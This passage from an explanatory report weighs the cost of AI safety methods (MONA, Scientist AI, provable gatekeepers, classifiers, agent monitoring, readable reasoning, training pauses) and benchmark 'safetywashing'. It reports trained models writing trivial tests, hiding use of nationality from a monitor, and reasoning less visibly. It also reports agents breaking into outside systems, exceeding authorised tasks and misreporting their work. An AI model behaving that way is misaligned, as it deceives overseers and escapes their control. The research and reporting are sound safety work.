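|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages trivial tests because it adds the two scores, while MONA encourages thorough ones because it uses only the overseer's score to judge the tests. This works even if the overseer doesn't know that trivial tests are part of a trick, as long as they look slightly worse to the overseer than thorough ones.

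The real experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary model earned more reward in training, but the MONA model did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen.

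In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on its summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers made up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about that much. The ordinary model scored higher, although a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. The ordinary model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

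The size of MONA's alignment tax therefore depends on how one measures performance. MONA had a positive tax in both experiments when measured by the reward that the developer sees in training, but a negative tax when measured by the quality of the finished programs. A developer who required safety methods to be competitive on training reward would have rejected the method that produced better programs. However, Farquhar and colleagues designed these tasks to reward cheating, so the results don't show what the tax would be on ordinary work.

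Farquhar and colleagues expected a real loss of performance in other cases. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the overseer's foresight is perfect. They also proved that if approval reflects the results an expert would expect to achieve from each position, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert. A MONA agent can therefore surpass people, but it won't learn a good strategy whose merits its overseer cannot see.

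### How far the evidence for MONA goes

The method does not prevent some kinds of cheating. A model can still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, because this takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this with a small penalty for long programs. The agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking. The AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan (2025) raised a related objection in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, using an example he credited to Richard Ngo. An AI is writing a book, and an overseer approves the first paragraph because they expect the book to sell well. They don't realise that it will be propaganda for AI, so their mistaken forecast leads them to reward the AI's long plan.

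Filan also questioned why MONA had worked in the programming experiment. If the overseer scored only correctness, trivial tests would earn as much as thorough ones, so training would not discourage them. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably rated thorough tests slightly higher, as a person would, and that the team had not tried an overseer that didn't. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the outcome was much the same. They suspected that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. In both experiments, part of the good behaviour may have come from tendencies the models already had.

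Whether MONA prevents cheating depends heavily on how the overseer forms its judgement. In a variant of the loan experiment, the overseer let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and based its approval on the resulting decision. The cheating came back because the model learned to write summaries that nudged the copy toward the right answer. An overseer that uses real or simulated results gives the agent more to learn from but restores the incentive that MONA was meant to remove.

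Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied what happens when a learned model supplies the approval. In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. Heath ran the experiment with learned approval and took the results for ordinary training and perfect approval from the MONA team's released data.

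| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The last agent had less than 0.2% of the training, so the drop from 99.9% to 11.9% is poor evidence of a large alignment tax. Its clean record is also poor evidence of safety, since an agent that has hardly learned to push a box is unlikely to have learned to block a camera. Heath, an independent researcher whose preprint has not been peer reviewed, attributed the failures to too little training and made no general claim about learned approval. Perfect approval came from the known best strategy for the game, which no overseer of a real task will have. The third row is therefore closest to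 how developers would have to use MONA, but nobody yet knows how well that setup would do with full training.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, except where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. They thought those systems could do too little harm to justify the possible loss of performance, and recommended closer monitoring instead. MONA is thus a clear example of a slower design that worked in small experiments but that its own inventors set aside because it might reduce performance. They set it aside only for the time being, and a leading AI company had paid for the research.

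### A predictor that does not act

The second design would do without agents. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would try to explain the world without trying to change it. One part would propose theories that could account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. To judge whether an action is dangerous, it would average over the theories, giving more weight to the likelier ones:

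P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose one theory has a 90% probability and implies that an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while a rival theory has a 10% probability and implies a 20% chance. The probability-weighted average is about 2.1%. If the limit is 1%, a Scientist AI serving as a guardrail for another system would block the action, even though it would be almost harmless if the more likely theory is true.

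A guardrail that gives weight to unlikely theories will stop many harmless actions, and the user has to run the guardrail as well as the agent it supervises. Without an agent, the Scientist AI can advise on how to run a warehouse but cannot run it. Nobody can weigh every possible theory, so a working version would need approximations, and its safety would depend on how good they are. The 2025 paper set out a research plan and did not measure these drawbacks on a working system.

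The argument for safety is that a system with no goals has no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off. But training a system only to predict may not keep it free of goals. In the discussion of his dilemma, Kokotajlo suggested that an agent might emerge because agents are a simple and powerful way to do many difficult things. A model that predicts text might also simulate a person deciding what to write, and the simulated person might start to pursue their own aims. Another participant replied that these would be accidents. Developers can remove the agent and lose little performance unless good prediction depends on something like an agent. The same participant thought that having ideas and understanding things did not require an agent, and that a research assistant without goals could help solve the remaining safety problems.

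In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop this design with about $30 million from donors, so the competitiveness requirement did not prevent the research from starting. It would become an obstacle later, if the system worked and companies still preferred AI that acts by itself. The system would be easier to sell as a guardrail than as a replacement for agents, since companies could add it to the agents they already have.

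### Proof before action

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues described the most demanding of the three designs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The design has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example by capping the probability of a particular harm. A verifier checks a proof that the AI's outputs meet the specification if the world model is right. In the version that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to fund, a "gatekeeper" would let an AI act only with such a proof.

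One kind of proof uses a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. B is never negative, it is at least 1 in every dangerous state, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. If such a function exists, the probability of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most the value of B at the start. Suppose a machine is ten steps from danger. Each minute it moves one step closer with probability 1/3 or one step further away with probability 2/3. Let B = 1/2ᵈ, where d is the distance from danger. The expected value of B after a minute is

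(1/3)(1/2ᵈ⁻¹) + (2/3)(1/2ᵈ⁺¹) = 1/2ᵈ

It has not risen, so the chance of ever reaching danger is at most 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Finding a suitable B can be very hard, but checking one is comparatively easy, so an untrusted AI can search for B while a small, trusted program checks it.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the real machine moves toward danger with probability 0.45 instead of the 1/3 assumed in the model, the true risk is about 13%, even though the proof is correct for the modeled machine. The model can be nearly exact for a computer program, but for an AI that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts, someone would have to describe mathematically how people respond and which responses count as harm.

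The best evidence for this approach comes from ordinary software. Under a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, researchers built systems with formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4. These components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with a crew aboard. But Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving seL4 correct had taken about 20 person-years, including the development of tools, while designing and writing its roughly 8,700 lines of code had taken about two. The effort needed for verification has usually grown quickly with the size of the program.

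### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million. Part of the money was for mathematical tools and part was for applications such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA also intended to award a single £18 million grant for machine learning. The recipient would have trained AI systems to use the tools, and it needed strong governance to ensure it put safety and the public interest first. ARIA funded several teams to prepare full proposals.

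ARIA cancelled the grant in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple wrote that leading AI models had improved faster than he had expected. He now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon "by default", which made a dedicated team seem much less valuable. He also said that the selection would more likely than not have ended without a winner. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not simply stop, Dalrymple and the chief executive quickly agreed to do so.

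Dalrymple's main reason was that there is little point in paying for something that companies will soon produce anyway, which resembles Critch's argument about neglect. He did not say that the design had failed, or that requiring proofs would make AI too slow or expensive for users. Nobody had built enough of the design to find out whether it would work. The work ARIA cancelled was itself an attempt to make AI more capable, though at a narrow task and for the sake of safety. One drawback that the explanation leaves out is that the abilities will now come from commercial developers, which don't have to meet the governance conditions ARIA had set.

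Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director when he became an adviser, gave a second reason in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026). The original plan was to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so the programme would instead help society withstand the effects of AI. This is closer to what the critics allege, because a gatekeeper that slows AI down needs widespread agreement, and ARIA stopped relying on one when that agreement looked unlikely to come in time. Dalrymple had likewise said that the programme needed to have an effect sooner because AI might change society sooner.

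The £18 million stayed within the programme and went to the mathematical tools. The work now focuses on computer security. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme offers funding to teams that use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team tries to break each result. Ammann expects AI to make such proofs much easier to produce. To show how fast AI can now write software, she cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If proofs become easier to produce in the same way, rapid progress in general AI will have made one part of a slower design more competitive.

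Critics could also cite the new direction as an example of their first claim. Dalrymple said that leading AI companies want difficult new tasks on which to train their models, and that ARIA would release its tools openly so that the companies could use them to improve formal reasoning. He called this a win-win, because better models would make the tools more useful. A proof checker is also harder to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. But formal reasoning has many uses, and Dalrymple now expects a programme that began as an alternative way to deploy AI to help companies train stronger models.

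### The argument over untested designs

Defenders of the competitiveness requirement can reply that being slow does not make a design safe. MONA removes one incentive to cheat but leaves others, a predictor may contain an agent, and a safety proof gives no assurance if its world model is wrong. Giving up half of an AI's usefulness is not worthwhile if the design fails in the situations that matter most. On this view, critics cannot count the rejection of these designs as a loss of safety, because nobody has shown that the designs would make AI safer, and the same money could have gone to a modest improvement that developers would certainly use.

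Critics answer that this reasoning is circular. If funders support only designs with proven benefits, an unfamiliar design will never get the funding it needs to prove its own. One of MONA's developers made a related argument in an online discussion of the paper, saying that if a company first tries the method when it badly needs it, it will get poor results because it will not have learned how to produce good approval. Such methods therefore need work while they still look unnecessary, when a competitiveness test is most likely to reject them.

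A small calculation suggests how to reconcile these positions. Suppose there are ten slower designs, each with a 10% chance of being much safer than ordinary AI. A small trial costs 1 unit and full development costs 20. Developing all ten would cost 200 units and yield one success on average. Suppose also that every good design passes its trial, along with a tenth of the bad ones. Running all ten trials costs 10 units, and on average 1.9 designs pass, one good and 0.9 bad. Developing those costs another 38, for a total of 48. Rejecting all ten at the start would cost nothing but would find no good designs. With these numbers, it makes sense to demand evidence before full development but not before a trial, though about half of the designs that pass will still be bad.

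All three designs received funding at the trial stage. Google DeepMind paid for MONA, donors paid for LawZero, and ARIA spent public money on mathematical tools. But no one has run the more expensive experiment of comparing a capable, fully trained AI built to one of these designs with an ordinary AI on the same realistic work, measuring both how useful they are and how often they do harm. These examples may also make funders look more generous than they are, since a design that nobody funded is unlikely to have produced a paper to discuss.

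Trials are easiest to arrange where a slower design doesn't have to beat every rival. A power station operator may accept software that takes ten times as long to write if it is much harder to attack, just as Leike thought an AI doing alignment research could bear a large alignment tax. ARIA's security projects are for settings like this, and attacks on each system will show whether the proofs prevented real failures. These tests will not show whether a gatekeeper could control an AI that deals with people, and nobody has yet written an adequate world model for that case.

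## What developers have paid for safety

Whether companies would use a slower design and whether a strict cost test does more good than harm both depend on developers' cost tolerance. Their past conduct gives a rough estimate of it. If a developer spends 20% more on computation for safety, its tolerance for added computation is at least 20%. If it rejects a method only because computation would rise by 30%, its tolerance is below 30%. Tolerance for running costs, lost performance and delays needs separate estimates, since a company might readily pay 20% more for computation but refuse to release a product a month late.

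### A filter that became cheap

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how much the running cost of a safety method can change. Each classifier is a language model trained to recognise dangerous material, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks the user's request, and another checks the main model's answer as it appears and cuts it off if necessary. Another model generates training examples for the classifiers from a written list of what to allow and what to block, which Anthropic calls a constitution.

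Anthropic's first prototype of the classifiers put protection ahead of usability and efficiency. It refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computation, according to the company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In a paper of the same name, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported on an improved version. In automated tests about chemical weapons, it refused more than 95% of attempts to get forbidden information, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals of real requests by 0.38 percentage points.

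Anthropic's researchers still thought this was too much, writing in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that it had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that checks each answer together with the request. The single classifier worked better but needed about 50% more computation than the earlier design.

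They then reduced the cost in two steps. First, a small classifier screened every exchange and passed only the most suspicious tenth to a large one. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, so the pair cost 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of what it would have cost to run the large one on every exchange. Together with newer, more efficient models, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper. Second, they screened exchanges with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced internally while writing its answer. Researchers at Anthropic had explored this kind of reuse in 2025, after finding that a separate filter could add about 25% to the cost of running a model.

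The finished system used a fortieth as much compute as the single large classifier, and about a twenty-seventh as much as the 2025 design. Since the 2025 design had an overhead of 23.7%, the new system's should be about 0.9%, which agrees with the figure of about 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

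A strict limit on measured overhead would have ended this work at the first prototype. A limit of zero would have ruled out every version, including the one that adds 1%. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market. A limit set there would have ruled out the 2025 version, and with it the research that led to a version well within the limit. But a supporter of the competitiveness requirement can answer that Christiano's standard is whether a method could plausibly become competitive. A filter that reuses the main model's computation plausibly could, so a reviewer who judged its potential might have let the project continue.

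The goal of being competitive also helped the project. Sharma and colleagues made practical deployment one of their three aims, along with protection and flexibility, and Cunningham and colleagues set out to reduce the remaining costs. Their work produced a cheaper filter, not a more capable main model, so in this case the pressure to be competitive did not lead to the capability gains that critics fear. However, one success doesn't show how many expensive prototypes stay expensive. The project also had unusual support because Sharma and colleagues worked under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the dangers of its models.

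### The cost of monitoring agents

OpenAI has accepted a much larger computing overhead for monitoring its own models. In July 2026, AI agents that it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored its most advanced training runs and its internal use of its best models. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model that summer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored.

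The 20% increase applies only to the monitored work. If that work made up a third of OpenAI's computing bill, the whole bill would rise by about 7%. The estimate covers computation but not staff time or interrupted work. When the system raises its most serious alarm, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

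Like Anthropic's classifiers, OpenAI's system runs lightweight detectors on everything and more compute-intensive checks on whatever looks suspicious. But its overhead is about 20 times as high, probably because the later checks cover everything an agent has done and look for many kinds of misconduct, including data theft and tampering with safeguards. The low overhead of a filter for one kind of dangerous content is therefore weak evidence that monitoring agents will have low overhead.

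Monitoring during training fits Leike's view that internal research can tolerate a higher alignment tax. But when OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, it extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI therefore accepted some overhead even where it could lose customers to rivals.

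Safeguards also inconvenience customers. Two days before the release, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review it before it continues, while a task run through the API stops. OpenAI also limited the model's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers at first, so it gave up some customers who would have paid for them.

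### The price of readable reasoning

Some safeguards require a developer to give up some of the model's performance. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and this chain of thought often shows what the model is about to do and why. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) divided its usefulness for monitoring into legibility, meaning that a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning that it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The models they tested did well on both, but they warned that changes in training or design could destroy this advantage.

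In December 2025, OpenAI used the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computation needed to keep a model's written reasoning informative. Suppose a large model solves a problem after writing a few words, using 100 units of computation. A smaller model solves it equally well but has to write out a long argument, using 130. The longer argument gives a monitor more to check, so a developer might choose the smaller model and accept a monitorability tax of 30%. Customers who never see the reasoning have no reason to pay more, because the answers are no better.

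The design of Astra shows how large this tax could become. An ordinary language model passes information through many layers of calculation to produce a piece of text, which it then uses to produce the next piece. A looped model passes information through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything, so some of its reasoning never becomes text. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that OpenAI had used this technique in part of Astra, and that looped models in published studies had matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computation.

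By the measure Leike proposed, the tax on a developer that avoids looping is 100% if looping saves half the computation, since the developer needs two units where a rival needs one. If looping saves 90%, the tax is 900%. These figures come from research models, and the saving in Astra may be much smaller. A company that keeps all of its model's reasoning in words also makes the model easier to copy, because rivals can train their own models on that reasoning.

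Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. If so, OpenAI gave up some, but not all, of the efficiency for the sake of monitoring. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Other critics were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to help create an industry standard.

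When OpenAI released Astra, it reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's safety documentation, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI did not attribute the decrease to the looped design, and Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for other reasons. The decrease therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI traded monitorability for efficiency. But the company released Astra without first restoring the lost monitorability, so there was a limit to what it would give up to preserve it.

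In its defence, OpenAI said that Astra was better aligned and that more monitoring would catch the remaining misbehaviour. On more than 54,000 simulated programming tasks, its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by GPT-5.6 Sol. This is hard to interpret, because a monitor that gets less information from a model's reasoning may also raise fewer flags. A test of what the models did is better evidence. When OpenAI gave them very hard security tasks and an opportunity to cheat, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs and Astra in none. If Astra really is better behaved, OpenAI gained safety in one respect and lost it in another, which a single figure for the alignment tax would not show.

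### Training pauses and a shelved release

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release while it improved the security of its research systems. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly slowed work on a model specifically because it could attack computers. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

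A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI said that during the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, then repaired the weaknesses they found (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Training resumed on 1 October, with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

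Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. Its models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had paused outside security tests of unreleased models. It had also paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with a system for scoring them. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong post, said the pause in training was plausibly much more expensive than the pause in testing. The post also stressed that neither company had come close to stopping all its work.

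| Company | What it gave up in 2026 | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recent progress in training Claude Mythos Preview (February) | 3 days of training |
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments (April) | About a month |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models for release (summer) | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run (summer) | Until 28 August |
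| Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments (summer) | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models (September) | 11 days |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, expected in October | No new date given |

OpenAI's two short pauses add up to 25 days and stopped only part of its work. That is a quarter of the 100 days that decided the outcome in Kokotajlo's scenario of a sudden breakthrough. The pauses were long enough to matter to a company whose rivals release a new model every few months, but they don't show that OpenAI would accept a design that takes a year longer to build.

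OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian account based on Reuters, OpenAI confirmed the decision a few weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the new model had improved in some ways but did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks or tell users accurately what it had done. Such faults also make a product worse, since a company would hesitate to give its accounts to an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports the results. OpenAI may therefore have lost fewer sales than one would expect from the model's abilities, and it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

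Anthropic made some of its sacrifices before the embarrassing incidents, so they were not all damage control. In February it discarded three days of training after finding that Mythos Preview had begun to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. In April it found that a small share of training runs had accidentally rewarded the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to conceal what it is doing. It then froze all changes to its training environments while staff rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. In a separate effort to improve security that spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

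To measure the effect of the work on training environments, Anthropic trained a model in 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, this model attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. This suggests that checking environments carefully improves safety, although a model trained only on flawed environments is an extreme comparison. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for this checking, since a model that learns to fool its scorers learns less about the task.

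After their pauses, both companies returned to the same general kind of training with better isolation and monitoring, so the pauses don't show lasting adoption of a more burdensome design. They do refute the claim that developers will give up nothing for safety, and some of the new safeguards remain, including the extra monitoring and the removal of internet access during training. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that good pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her view, cautioned that there was no assurance the companies would keep taking that time, partly because of market pressure.

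### A promise to pause

In February 2026, six months before its summer pause, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, especially if other developers did not make similar commitments.

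The change matches the race model's prediction that, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. It suggests Anthropic was unwilling to promise an open-ended delay that its rivals might not share. The policy replaced the pledge with a public list of safety goals and regular risk reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company expects to publish a report every three to six months and describes the goals as "no hard commitments".

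Anthropic's later conduct was more cautious than its policy required, but the two are consistent. A pause of several weeks does a company limited harm, and OpenAI was also holding back some of its training that summer, so neither company fell as far behind the other as it would have by stopping alone. A company that pledges to stop until safeguards are adequate could lose its whole position in the market. Developers may therefore be fairly willing to accept short delays but reluctant to accept long ones that they bear alone.

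The difference matters for research on slower designs because a researcher who needs five years to develop a method cannot plan around a pause that a company might choose after its next accident. Anthropic itself distinguished decisions within one company from coordination across the field, and in its August statement it called for the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

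### How law can raise cost tolerance

A law can make developers accept a safety method without changing what they value. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $5 million and saves it $6 million by preventing accidents. If its rivals don't adopt the safeguard, their lower prices take $3 million of its business. The company would then lose $2 million overall by adopting it, so it doesn't. If a law requires every rival to adopt the safeguard too, the company keeps that business and gains $1 million.

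Rules are harder to enforce when the safeguard benefits the public more than the company. If a $5 million safeguard saves the company only $2 million, the company gains $3 million by breaking the rule. A $20 million fine with a 10% chance of detection costs an offender $2 million on average, too little to deter it. If audits raise the chance of detection to 50%, the average cost rises to $10 million and complying is cheaper. Audits can therefore make a company willing to accept a more expensive safeguard even if the fine stays the same. They also make it easier for one company to trust that another is paying for safeguards too.

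Illinois's SB 315 applies this idea by requiring audits. How far audits raise tolerance depends on what the auditor has to check. If the standard is a fixed limit on risk, a company may have to do whatever is necessary to meet it. If the auditor only compares a company's conduct with its own published policy, the company can reduce its obligations by promising less. A pledge to pause would give an auditor something much more definite to check than a goal that the company says is not a hard commitment.

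Many of the decisions in this section remain voluntary. OpenAI chose how much looping to use in Astra, how much monitorability to give up and how long to pause. It judged the model against its own Preparedness Framework, which it said it would revise. Anthropic chose which training environments to stop using and when to start again. An audit can reveal such decisions, but a company that has broken no rule can decide differently next time.

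Voluntary reviews have similar limits. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The reviewers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the repairs. A legal duty to let auditors return and check repairs would add to the cost of a review, and it would apply equally to companies that would never have invited one.

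## Measuring and limiting capability gains in safety research

Developers accept some drawbacks in exchange for safety, so a funder could in principle look for methods that developers are likely to use without favouring those that make AI more capable. The funder would have to distinguish safety gains from gains in general capabilities, which is difficult because many safety tests also measure capability.

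### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely the two go together. Their title is a word for presenting capability gains as progress in safety. They took models' results on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most from model to model. This sum is a model's capabilities score:

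capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is how far the model is above or below average on the first test, in standard deviations, and w₁ is that test's weight. Among 26 chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in results. Among 27 base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, a score built the same way accounted for 78.3%.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the chat models by capabilities score and by results on each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation. This is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low.

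| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests worded to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
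| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

QuALITY is included among the safety benchmarks because researchers use it to study how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. The correlations with training computation were similar, so a company could raise many of its safety scores just by training a larger model.

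It was hard to predict a benchmark's group from its description. For example, in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the correlation was −0.37 for questions that the accompanying text leaves open and 0.77 for questions that it answers.

A negative correlation between safety scores and capabilities is also a problem. WMDP is a knowledge test scored in reverse, so a model can do well on it by knowing very little. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 paper, makes the similar point that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon. A funder who rewarded only this kind of safety would end up paying for weak models.

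### Results for later models

That study dates from the time of Llama 3, released in April 2024. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's work are safe or unsafe. Models' scores on the general knowledge test MMLU had a correlation of 0.71 with their accuracy on R-Judge, averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records they correctly called safe. When Wang and colleagues had earlier tested just nine models, the second correlation was 0.85.

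Similarly, an apparent trade-off disappeared when they added more models. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records tended to carry out more of the harmful tasks in another benchmark, AgentHarm. The correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

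The borderline results in *Safetywashing* also call for caution because they come from only 26 chat models. If those models were independent draws, an observed correlation of 0.40 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, and an observed 0.80 with one from about 0.6 to 0.9. The real uncertainty is larger because several of the models came from the same developers. The high correlations are therefore fairly secure, but low correlations can't be reliably distinguished from moderate ones.

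Wang and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge tended to do better on ordinary tasks and worse on a test of misconduct. A combined score on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, had a correlation of 0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, likewise notes early evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Wang and colleagues called their analysis exploratory and ran each model only once per benchmark, so their correlations may change with more models, as their earlier ones did.

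### What a correlation across models leaves open

A high correlation across models does not show that a particular safety method adds capability. Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows why. One way to measure it is the Brier score, for which lower is better. If a model always reports the same confidence, c, and a is the share of its answers that are right, a simple form of the score is

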